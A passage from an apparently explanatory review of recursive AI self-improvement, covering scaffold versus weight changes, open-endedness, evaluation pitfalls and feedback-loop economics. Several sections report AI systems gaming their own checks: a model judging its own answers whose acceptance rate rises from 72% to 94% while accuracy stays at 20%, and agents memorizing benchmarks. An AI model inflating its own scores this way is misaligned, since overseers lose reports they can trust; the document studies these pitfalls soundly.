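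They predict that coverage will level off with each of the first three scaffolds, and that it will do so at a higher level when a scaffold adds new abilities. Coverage could level off and then rise again during a run only with S3, after the agent builds a useful tool. If coverage were the same for all four scaffolds, M1 would fail for these scaffolds. If the gains in every case declined like the changes in the human sessions, ordinary editing habits would be enough to explain the data.

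This would be a good test of M1, but it couldn't establish M2. If the agent with S3 stopped improving, it might have reached the model's ceiling or just built poor tools. One way to find out would be to give the same frozen model a scaffold designed by a stronger model or an expert. Any further improvement would show that the agent had stopped below the ceiling.

### What scaffold changes and weight changes have each achieved

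In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including prompting methods, tools and scaffolding. To compare them on a common scale, they estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. If giving a model a web browser improves its score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

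Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. These estimates apply to particular benchmarks and to models from 2023 or earlier. Some of the techniques also fine-tuned the model, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost, so not every gain came with frozen weights. The results suggest that a newly trained model's performance was a poor guide to its ceiling. However, two techniques that each match a fivefold increase in compute may not match a 25-fold increase together, because they may fix the same failures.

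In a more recent experiment, reported in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Tailin Zhou kept the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash frozen and had the model rewrite its own scaffold for text-based games over five rounds. Average progress on five sets of games rose from 18.9% to 33.1%. When the model could also rewrite the procedure it used for revising the scaffold, the average reached 41.4%, so 33.1% can't have been the limit for those weights. The ceiling may be higher than 41.4%, because Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning while it played. Most of the gain usually came in the first round, and on one game performance fell in the fifth.

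The score on the hardest set of games, based on the dungeon game NetHack, rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%. Zhou attributes this partly to a limit on what the model can do, which no scaffold can overcome. He also describes a second limit. The model needs informative scores to tell a better scaffold from a worse one, and it doesn't get them when nearly every version scores zero. The NetHack result fits both explanations.

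*SIA* gives the most direct comparison between changing only the scaffold and changing both the scaffold and the weights. Researchers at Hexo Labs had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise the scaffold around another model, gpt-oss-120b. The system then trained a small set of additional weights for gpt-oss-120b.

| Task | Initial scaffold | Best with scaffold changes alone | Best with weight changes as well |
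|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal cases by charge (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running a routine on a graphics chip (microseconds, lower is better) | About 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The researchers conclude that training gave the model knowledge that no scaffold change could supply. Their design doesn't support such a strong claim. Training began only after the scaffold changes had stalled, and they ran no comparison in which the system spent the same extra effort on more scaffold changes.

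The gene-activity task is a clear counterexample. The improvement came from two lines of code that round the estimated counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. The search for better scaffolds never tried this, but nothing about the frozen weights ruled it out, since a person could have added the two lines to the scaffold in a minute. The search stopped at a score of 0.241, but the ceiling was at least 0.289.

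During training on the legal task, the software ran the model's programs on the test cases that also determined the final score, so some of the 20-point gain may come from fitting those cases. When only the scaffold changed, Sonnet rebuilt it around a conventional text classifier, a small program that learns from labelled examples which sequences of characters go with which charge. This gave the scaffold learned weights of its own, so the frozen weights of gpt-oss-120b didn't determine everything the agent could learn about criminal charges.

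Of the three results, the graphics-chip one is the best evidence that some skills are much easier to reach through training. Scaffold changes made the routine only slightly faster, and training then made it about twelve times faster. But the size of this effect is uncertain. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract about a closely related system with the same three types of task, reports that weight changes reduced the running time by 19%, compared with 92% in *SIA*. It also reports a gain of 16 points on the legal task, compared with 20 in *SIA*. These differences can't be explained without details of both sets of runs.

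### Scaffolds that can change the weights

The ceiling argument doesn't apply if the agent can use its scaffold to change its own weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and is then trained on it. They say this raises V*(W) itself, so M2 doesn't hold. SEAL has a different limit, because its performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated.

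*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct method. A model with 27 billion weights received its own weights and its graded answers. It looked for the cause of its mistakes, edited the weights without training, ran itself on practice problems to test the edits, and submitted only those that worked. Its accuracy rose over eight consecutive sessions. In one model family, only the largest model improved, while the smaller ones either made no edits or damaged themselves. An agent that can do this may be able to raise its own ceiling, though eight sessions are too few to show how long it could continue.

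## What open-ended improvement would look like

An agent that has improved for eight rounds may stop improving at the ninth, so no run of successes proves that improvement will continue. We can still define open-ended improvement and say what evidence would point to it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if the things it produces stay both novel and learnable.

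### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues call the things a system produces artifacts. These can be scientific papers, strategies for a game or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the error in that prediction, and E means the average over chance, the conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something further on is harder to predict.
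- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the earlier artifacts makes any given later one easier to predict.

Their informal example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 10 | Error on paper 20 | Error on paper 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
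| 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 19 | (already read) | 1 | 4 |

The errors rise along each row because later papers are more surprising, and fall down each column because reading helps.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition because the viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that nothing is more surprising than what came before. A television that keeps being switched to unrelated channels provides plenty of novelty but fails the learnability condition, because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

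The definition doesn't require the artifacts to get more useful. An agent could write one ingenious tool after another, each building on the last, and never solve a task that it couldn't solve before. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer's measure of error to determine which features of an artifact matter. For open-ended improvement, that measure has to reflect usefulness. The definition also sets no minimum rate at which novelty must grow. Novelty could keep rising without ever passing a fixed limit, like the speed of the self-compiling compiler.

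### Open-ended to whom

A claim that a system is open-ended is incomplete unless the observer is specified. Suppose a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. An engineering student finds the designs new and can learn from them, so of the three, only the student would find the system open-ended.

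The same is true of AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. Its strategies kept surprising expert players, who could also learn from them. An average player would eventually stop learning from such a program, and an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never learn anything from it. So a system that is still improving can stop being open-ended to people once it is too advanced for them to learn from.

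Observers also have limited time, so they can't confirm by watching that a system will keep producing novelty forever. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

They also argue that current foundation models (general-purpose models such as language models) are not open-ended to an observer who can model their training data, for much the same reason as the noisy television. But a model's output also depends on the text it receives, and they accept that a model could in principle keep combining ideas in new ways if something outside it checked whether the results were valid. A scaffold can supply both the changing text and the check, so the definition doesn't rule out a system built on a frozen model. They give Voyager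 as an early example. It is an agent for the game Minecraft that sets itself tasks and saves the skills that work, without changing the underlying model's weights.

### Open-ended search without open-ended results

"Open-ended" also describes a kind of search that keeps many variants and follows no set route, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive. The steps towards a good solution may not look like the solution, so a search that always builds on the highest-scoring variant can miss them.

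A search like this can still stop producing new results. A system called POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, and sometimes moves an agent to another course. Some of its agents crossed courses that direct training couldn't solve. But POET will stop improving once its agents can cross every course its settings can describe.

Leaving the goal open doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep improving. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent built on a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, ten rounds of up to three hours each to improve itself. In the freest setting, the agent was given no particular skill to work on and received no benchmark scores. In 29 hours it produced one accepted new version, which changed only the scaffold, although the agent could also have retrained its model.

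| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 65.2% | 73.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 12.4% | 9.0% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 82.0% | 77.2% |

The mathematics gain is three more correct answers in 90 attempts. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the changes instead, it produced ten accepted versions in about 75 minutes, and the final one scored lower than the original on all four benchmarks. The software accepted any version that was valid and could run, so the number of accepted versions did not measure progress.

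### Why a fixed benchmark is not enough

A fixed benchmark can't show unlimited improvement because its scores have a maximum. An agent scoring near 100% may still be learning things the benchmark doesn't cover. AlphaGo partly avoided this problem by playing against copies of itself. The rules of the game stayed the same while its opponent improved along with it, but most useful tasks have no such opponent.

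A fixed benchmark can also mislead long before it runs out, if a system keeps using it to decide which changes to keep. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when none of the proposed changes is any better than the original. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, each score contains independent random error, and the system accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. On average it will accept

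1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

changes. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the score will appear to rise by about five points. The seven rewrites that Weco AI's search accepted would therefore be weak evidence of progress without the company's tests on other benchmarks.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by telling the system only whether a change passed and by limiting the risk of false acceptances over the whole run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that false acceptances in these experiments fell from as many as 20.7% with other methods to none. Sun and colleagues have so far tested their method only on a machine learning classification task.

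### Systems that change their own evaluator

A system that sets its own standard can lower it, so its scores may rise without any real improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study in which a model judged its own answers. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other families of models accepted many of the same mistakes, so using a different AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem.

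Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator change but check each new one against a fixed reference. In one experiment, their system rewrote both coding agents and the AI reviewers that helped to grade them, using frozen models:

1. For a stretch of the search, one reviewer stays fixed and grades every coding agent's work. The benchmark's own tests also count.
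2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival reviewers and scores them on code changes that already carry a record of acceptance or rejection.
3. A rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on this reference.
4. The software then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never compares marks given to different standards.

On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, this search and one with a fixed evaluator at first did about equally well for the same cost. The fixed-evaluator search then stopped finding better agents, while this search kept improving. Its best agent solved 82.1% of the tasks held back for the final test, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from the fixed-evaluator search.

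This suggests that a fixed evaluator can stop a search before it reaches the limit of what the frozen model can do. The result doesn't show open-ended improvement, because the reference stays fixed and may limit how good the reviewers can get, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. Their system can also be biased towards its own work. In an experiment on mathematical proofs, the evolved agent looked better than one designed by people only when the grading panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

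*EvalResearchBench* (2026) had nine AI research agents design cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks. The substitute that best matched the benchmarks the agents knew about was not the best match for the hidden ones. A human-chosen sample of public tasks remained a strong competitor to the agents' designs.

### What researchers think is missing

Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, said in an interview that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification" (reported in Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He argues that an open-ended algorithm may stop after its first loop if the AI can't tell whether its work is any good.

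Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining, and he puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that open-ended algorithms "produce endless discovery". AdA and POET don't support a claim that strong. Clune also has a financial interest in the idea, since he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to pursue it.

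Clune compares open-ended algorithms to scientists, who run an experiment, check whether the data support their hypothesis and then choose the next experiment. Evaluation is central to that comparison too. He and Yang seem to disagree mainly about how hard it will be to build a good enough evaluator.

Even a good evaluator may not be enough to keep a system improving. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can judge its answers honestly and still work on a question that is no longer worth answering. It can't detect this itself, because it is still doing well by its own criteria. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) call the ability to recognise promising problems in advance "interestingness", and consider it a bottleneck for recursive self-improvement. They prove, in an idealised setting, that expected progress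 depends exponentially on how recently the last breakthrough came, so a long gap since the last one would suggest that less progress lies ahead.

### What an observer should look for

The clearest sign of open-ended improvement would be gains that don't shrink over many rounds when every round gets the same amount of computing power. The measure would need room to keep rising, for example through a steady supply of harder tasks. In published results, gains often shrink or reverse. ECG-RSI gained 13.07, 3.01 and then 0.38 points on outside benchmarks over three rounds. In RSIBench-Data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one.

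Many studies don't collect the evidence needed to see such a pattern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 45 that claimed accumulating gains, 27 tested the system independently at several points during the process. Only 20 of the 90 repeated the whole process and tested the results of at least two runs. An AI assistant did much of the survey's classification and made frequent errors, but people who classified a random sample also found few repeated runs.

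Another sign would be success on kinds of task that nobody specified. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed while three methods revised an agent's scaffold using one game. They then tested the agent on new versions of that game, harder versions and different games. The agent improved on new versions at the same difficulty in 16 of 18 cases, but the gains didn't consistently carry over to other games. Practice on Hero made agents better at Sweepmine, for example, but practice on Sweepmine made them slightly worse at Hero. The researchers chose all of these games. An agent that took up a new kind of problem by itself and solved it would be a stronger sign.

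The gains should also show up on tests that the system had no access to and that played no part in choosing its changes. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another system that rewrites coding agents, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used during the search. On two separate benchmarks, the same scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which is useful but much less than the 42-point gain on the search tasks.

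### What can look like open-ended improvement

More computing power can produce a similar rise. On DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra with an ordinary scaffold scored 68.8% at low reasoning effort and 83.0% at high effort. The Red Queen search reached 82.1% at low effort by rewriting the scaffold. An observer couldn't tell from the scores alone which gain came from rewriting the scaffold. A steady gain of two points per round is also less impressive if each round uses twice as much computing power as the last.

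Swapping in a newer model can raise an agent's score even if the scaffold hasn't improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent gained almost ten points on SWE-bench from a newer Claude model alone. To separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, researchers can run both the old and new scaffolds on the new model and count only the difference between their scores.

A system may also have memorized a benchmark. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because an agent can store answers in its notes or write code for particular problems. It could then score 100% on the old problems and do no better than before on new ones. Xu and colleagues guard against this by generating new problems from templates and rejecting any practice problem that duplicates one in the final test.

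## When improvement pays for itself and when it compounds

Every round of self-improvement uses computing power, testing and people's time, so an agent can keep getting better after the gains have stopped being worth their price. It can also earn plenty of money without getting any better at improving itself. There are three thresholds here:

- Break-even: a round of improvement is worth more than it costs.
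- Self-funding: the gains bring in enough money to pay for the next round, without outside funding.
- Self-sustaining compounding: each gain raises the rate of further gains by enough that progress speeds up without extra people, money or computing power from outside.

### Three rounds that pay and one that doesn't

Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year in computing bills to have an agent do a fixed amount of work. Each round of revising the scaffold costs $20,000 and halves the bill. The company will replace the agent after a year, so only one year's savings count.

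| Round | Bill before | Bill after | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 | −$7,500 |

The first three rounds each save more than they cost, leaving the company $115,000 ahead. It could easily afford a fourth round but would lose $7,500 on it. That loss is easy to miss in the totals, because the four rounds together save $187,500 and cost $80,000. However many rounds the company runs, its total savings will never exceed $200,000.

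The agent's efficiency doubles every round, which would look like exponential progress on a chart. Each doubling is worth less than the last only because the remaining bill is smaller. If the company instead kept spending $200,000 and always had enough equally valuable work to fill the spare capacity, the value of each round would double. Even then, the agent wouldn't be getting better at improving itself, because every round would still double its efficiency at the same cost.

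Whether the process funds itself depends on who receives the money. Suppose a separate developer pays for the revisions and receives 15% of what its customer saves. The first round costs $20,000 and saves the customer $100,000, but the developer earns only $15,000, which won't pay for a second round. If every round instead earned the developer $25,000, the process could fund itself indefinitely without speeding up.

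Improvement doesn't have to pay for itself to compound, either, provided investors are willing to cover the losses. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies fund their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue.

### What belongs in the cost

The $20,000 should cover everything the company spends to get one usable change. Suppose the agent drafts ten changes, each costing $800 in model calls and $700 to test, and engineers spend 50 hours reviewing them at $100 an hour. If the company keeps only one of the ten, that change has cost $20,000. Anyone who counts only the successful draft will put the cost at $1,500 and wrongly conclude that the fourth round pays for itself. Failed drafts are common. Weco AI's search, for example, rejected 92 of its 99 rewrites.

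A change can also make every later run more expensive, which a benchmark score based only on success rate would not show. If an agent solves 60% of its tasks at $1 an attempt, each solved task costs about $1.67. A scaffold that makes the agent check its work twice might raise the success rate to 70% but double the cost of an attempt to $2, and each solved task would then cost about $2.86.

AI companies' spending on agents has risen quickly. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart from OpenAI of how much its median researcher spends on coding agents (Willison, 2026). Spending was close to zero in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, which would be $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days. This suggests that OpenAI expects the agents to be worth a lot, but it doesn't show what the company gets in return.

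### What a gain is worth

To put a dollar value on a benchmark gain, a company has to estimate how much useful work it represents, and that estimate can be badly wrong. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, reports in its *Notes* that software maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a revised scaffold produces 150 more passing changes, and the company values each usable change at $150. The round seems to be worth $22,500, but if half the changes are unusable, it is worth $11,250, which is less than it cost.

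The value of a change also depends on how long it lasts, how often the agent uses it, and how much it helps later rounds. A change that costs $20,000 and saves ten cents per task pays for itself after 200,000 tasks. If a new model makes the change unnecessary after 50,000 tasks, the company has lost $15,000. The fourth round in the table would be worth running if it also raised the net gain from later rounds by more than $7,500.

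Anthropic measures some of its progress in compute multipliers. In a November 2026 video for prospective investors, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown says a 4x multiplier lets Anthropic train a given model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100, or use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. He says these multipliers "stack", and he expects the company to find them faster and faster as Claude learns to discover them by itself.

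Multipliers can stack without the company getting faster at finding them. If a company finds one 1.2x multiplier every month, the multipliers stack to about 8.9x in a year, but the company is no better at finding them in December than in January. Progress would accelerate only if the multipliers got larger or more frequent. Brown presents this as a belief about the future, and he was speaking for a company that was about to sell shares.

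### When each gain leads to further gains

The simplest model of compounding uses a single number, k, for how much further gain each unit of gain produces. If the first gain is g, the next is kg, the one after that is k²g, and the total is

g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

When k is below 1, the gains add up to g/(1 − k). At k = 0.6, the total is 2.5 times the first gain. At k = 1, every gain is as large as the first, so the total grows steadily without limit. Above 1, each gain is larger than the last. The table gives the total as a multiple of the first gain.

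| k | After 5 gains | After 20 gains | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 8.78 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5.00 | 20.00 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.11 | 57.27 | None |

The savings in the first example follow this pattern with k = 0.5. The process saves a lot at the start but is far from compounding without limit.

Steady progress doesn't show that k has reached 1. Suppose k is 0.6 and researchers contribute one new idea every round. The improvement per round rises towards 2.5 times what the researchers contribute and stays there for as long as they keep working. This looks like a system that keeps improving itself, but if the researchers left, each round's gain would be 40% smaller than the last.

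The formula also doesn't include time. With k = 1.1, twenty gains could take twenty days or twenty years. The value of k may also change, for example dropping from 1.1 to 0.5 once the agent has made the easy improvements.

### Earlier versions of the condition

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue in Good's argument as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if k stays below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

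In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a different threshold, the crossover, after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than the work of others. He describes the rate of improvement as the effort applied, weighted by its quality, divided by how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, a more capable system puts more effort into its own improvement, but progress still slows if the difficulty rises faster than the effort.

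The crossover therefore depends on who does the work, whereas k describes how much the work yields. An agent that makes every edit to its own scaffold could be past the crossover in its first round and still run out of useful edits in its fourth. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for cases on both sides of the crossover, from those where people do almost all the work to those where AI does most of it.

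Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) models what happens once AI has automated AI research. It holds computing power fixed, so all progress comes from better software, and it assumes that the amount of research labour is proportional to software quality. One of the main parameters is the return to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

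Each doubling of total effort takes less time than the last only if r is greater than 1. When total effort doubles, software becomes 2^r times as good, which provides 2^r times as much research labour. The next doubling requires twice as much additional work, so it takes 2/2^r times as long.

- If r = 0.5, each doubling of effort takes about 41% longer than the one before.
- If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
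- If r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates range from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1. Ho and Whitfill caution that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* similarly complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Nobody knows whether AI research meets the condition.

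### Feedback loops as a graph

Cunningham and eight other economists present the question as a graph. Each point is a quantity, such as computing power or the capability of AI models, and an arrow from one point to another means the first quantity helps produce the second. A feedback loop is a path along the arrows that returns to where it began.

The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If doing 1% more research produces 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

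The basic version of the model has two loops. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given capability takes half as much computing power. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capability of AI models.

- A → Ȧ. Earlier discoveries can make the next ones easier, or harder if researchers have already made the easy ones.
- A → C → Ȧ. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

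The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.3, their combined strength is 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a total above 1. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the amount of progress per year by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate goes up. With a total of 0.7, a tenfold rise in efficiency brings only five times as much progress per year, and the percentage growth rate halves. With a total of 1.2, it brings almost sixteen times as much, and the growth rate rises by 58%. When the total is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls, but progress continues because people in the model keep doing research.

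A total that stays above 1 has dramatic consequences. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) considers a capability I that improves at a rate of a·I^p, where a is a constant. If p is greater than 1, I becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if I starts at 1, a is 0.1 per year and p is 2, I becomes infinite after ten years. With p = 1, it would reach only about 2.7 by then. An infinite value means only that the equation has stopped describing a real system. The paper also examines limits on power, memory and communication that would prevent I from becoming infinite.

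The elasticities are unlikely to stay the same for so long. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI accelerates one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI reduces the second process's use to almost zero, the total falls from 100 units to about 50, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

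Progress might also speed up only in skills whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient. The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but that may not make it much better at running a business or treating patients.

The model also includes economic loops. More capable AI earns more, and the income pays for computing power and data, which make AI more capable still. These loops could sustain an acceleration that the research loop couldn't alone. If the research loop contributed 0.6 and two economic loops contributed 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1. Self-funding can therefore help produce compounding, but only if the money buys enough further improvement.

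### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues use three terms to estimate the strength of the research loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort | 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
| Points gained on the index when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7) | 6.5 |
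| Increase in research effort from one more point | Unknown |

For the product to exceed 1, the missing term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The first term corresponds to Forethought's r. Forethought assumes that research labour rises in proportion to software quality, which implies that the other two terms multiply to 1. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure those two terms instead.

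They roughly estimate the missing term from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That makes the product of the three terms about 0.56, so the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

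This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers themselves. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up all of research, because experiments still take time to run. If the true gain were twofold, it would come to only about 4% per point.

However, Cunningham and colleagues take their figure for algorithmic progress from a 2024 study, and they also list a 2026 estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still triples, the first term rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which would put the 9% estimate above it. Research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

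The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If each of the first ten points had added 4% and each of the last six had added 18%, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In a note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list possible bottlenecks in data, experiments and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. The calculation is most useful for identifying what companies would need to publish, such as how much of their research budget goes to running AI models and how much their research improves when they adopt a better model.

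### Fast progress without self-amplification

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Mikhail Burtsev gives a similar condition for self-amplifying progress:

R = χa/σ > 1

Here, a is how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. R plays much the same role as k. If capability in this model means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the condition is the same one Cunningham and colleagues use for their two basic loops.

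Burtsev's χ puts the burden of testing and review back into the calculation. If a is 3, σ is 2 and half the benefit survives, R is 0.75. If better testing and faster review raise the surviving share to 80%, R becomes 1.2, although the AI itself is no more capable. The surviving share can also fall. If an AI system produces 100 useful proposals a week and people have time to check 40, at least 60% of the benefit is delayed or lost. Doubling the number of proposals without adding reviewers raises that figure to 80%.

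In the model's basic form, more money or more researchers speed everything up but leave R unchanged, so a rich company with R below 1 can progress faster than a small one with R above 1. The delay between finding an improvement and benefiting from it also limits growth. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, the self-amplifying part can't grow faster than about 2.25-fold per year, even with unlimited research effort.

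Burtsev illustrates this by calculating how long AI takes to reach two levels of capability, one representing broadly human-level AI and the other AI far beyond that.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to the first level | Years to the second level |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 (R always below 1) | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 (R above 1 for a time) | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 15 (R far above 1 for a time) | 4.5 | 5.0 |

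Burtsev chose the baseline to match a survey in which the median expert expected such AI by 2050, and the other values to show different kinds of behaviour, so these are not forecasts. In the second row, feedback that never amplifies itself still brings the second level forward by 22 years. In the third row, R falls below 1 again well before AI reaches the first level, but the time already gained is not lost.

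Several organisations can also pass the threshold together even if none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from the other's published improvements, for a combined R of 1.1. This could matter for scaffolds, which are easy to copy because they are text and code. Measurements of one agent working alone would miss the effect.

### If the weights never change

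Both models are mainly about companies that train successors. The core loop Cunningham and colleagues describe depends on A, the efficiency of training, so it stops if nobody trains another model. A frozen agent might discover a much better training method and be unable to benefit from it. AlphaEvolve's faster training routine helped Google because it was going to train another Gemini model.

A shorter loop remains, in which a better scaffold makes the agent more capable and the more capable agent finds further improvements to the scaffold. The same rule applies, so the product of the elasticities along this loop must be large enough. Scaffold improvements add less capability as the agent approaches the limit of its frozen model. How much added capability helps the agent find further scaffold improvements is mostly unmeasured. Weco AI tested something close to this by putting an improved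 research agent in charge of the search, but the results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where results take few resources to check. Their examples are running a model more efficiently and getting better performance out of an existing one, both of which a frozen agent can do. They contrast this with designing new network architectures, which takes far more resources to check. The improvements a frozen agent can make may therefore be the easiest to automate, but they may also run out first.

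These gains could arrive quickly, though. An agent can start using a new tool within minutes, whereas a new model may take months to train. If one round takes a day and each gain leads to another 1.1 times as large, the thirtieth gain is almost 16 times as large as the first. The threshold is the same as for a company that trains successor models, but an agent with a fixed model could pass it, use up its easy improvements and drop below it in less time than the company needs for one round.

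The loops through money also partly remain. An agent that does paid work could buy more computing time, better data or access to other software. It could fund itself this way for years without compounding. If it used the money to call a stronger model, the original weights would no longer limit what it could do.

### Lambert's case for growing friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI will keep helping to improve AI, but not in a runaway process. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that a runaway process requires a closed loop, gains that get larger, and no loss of efficiency. He expects growing friction to undermine all three, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

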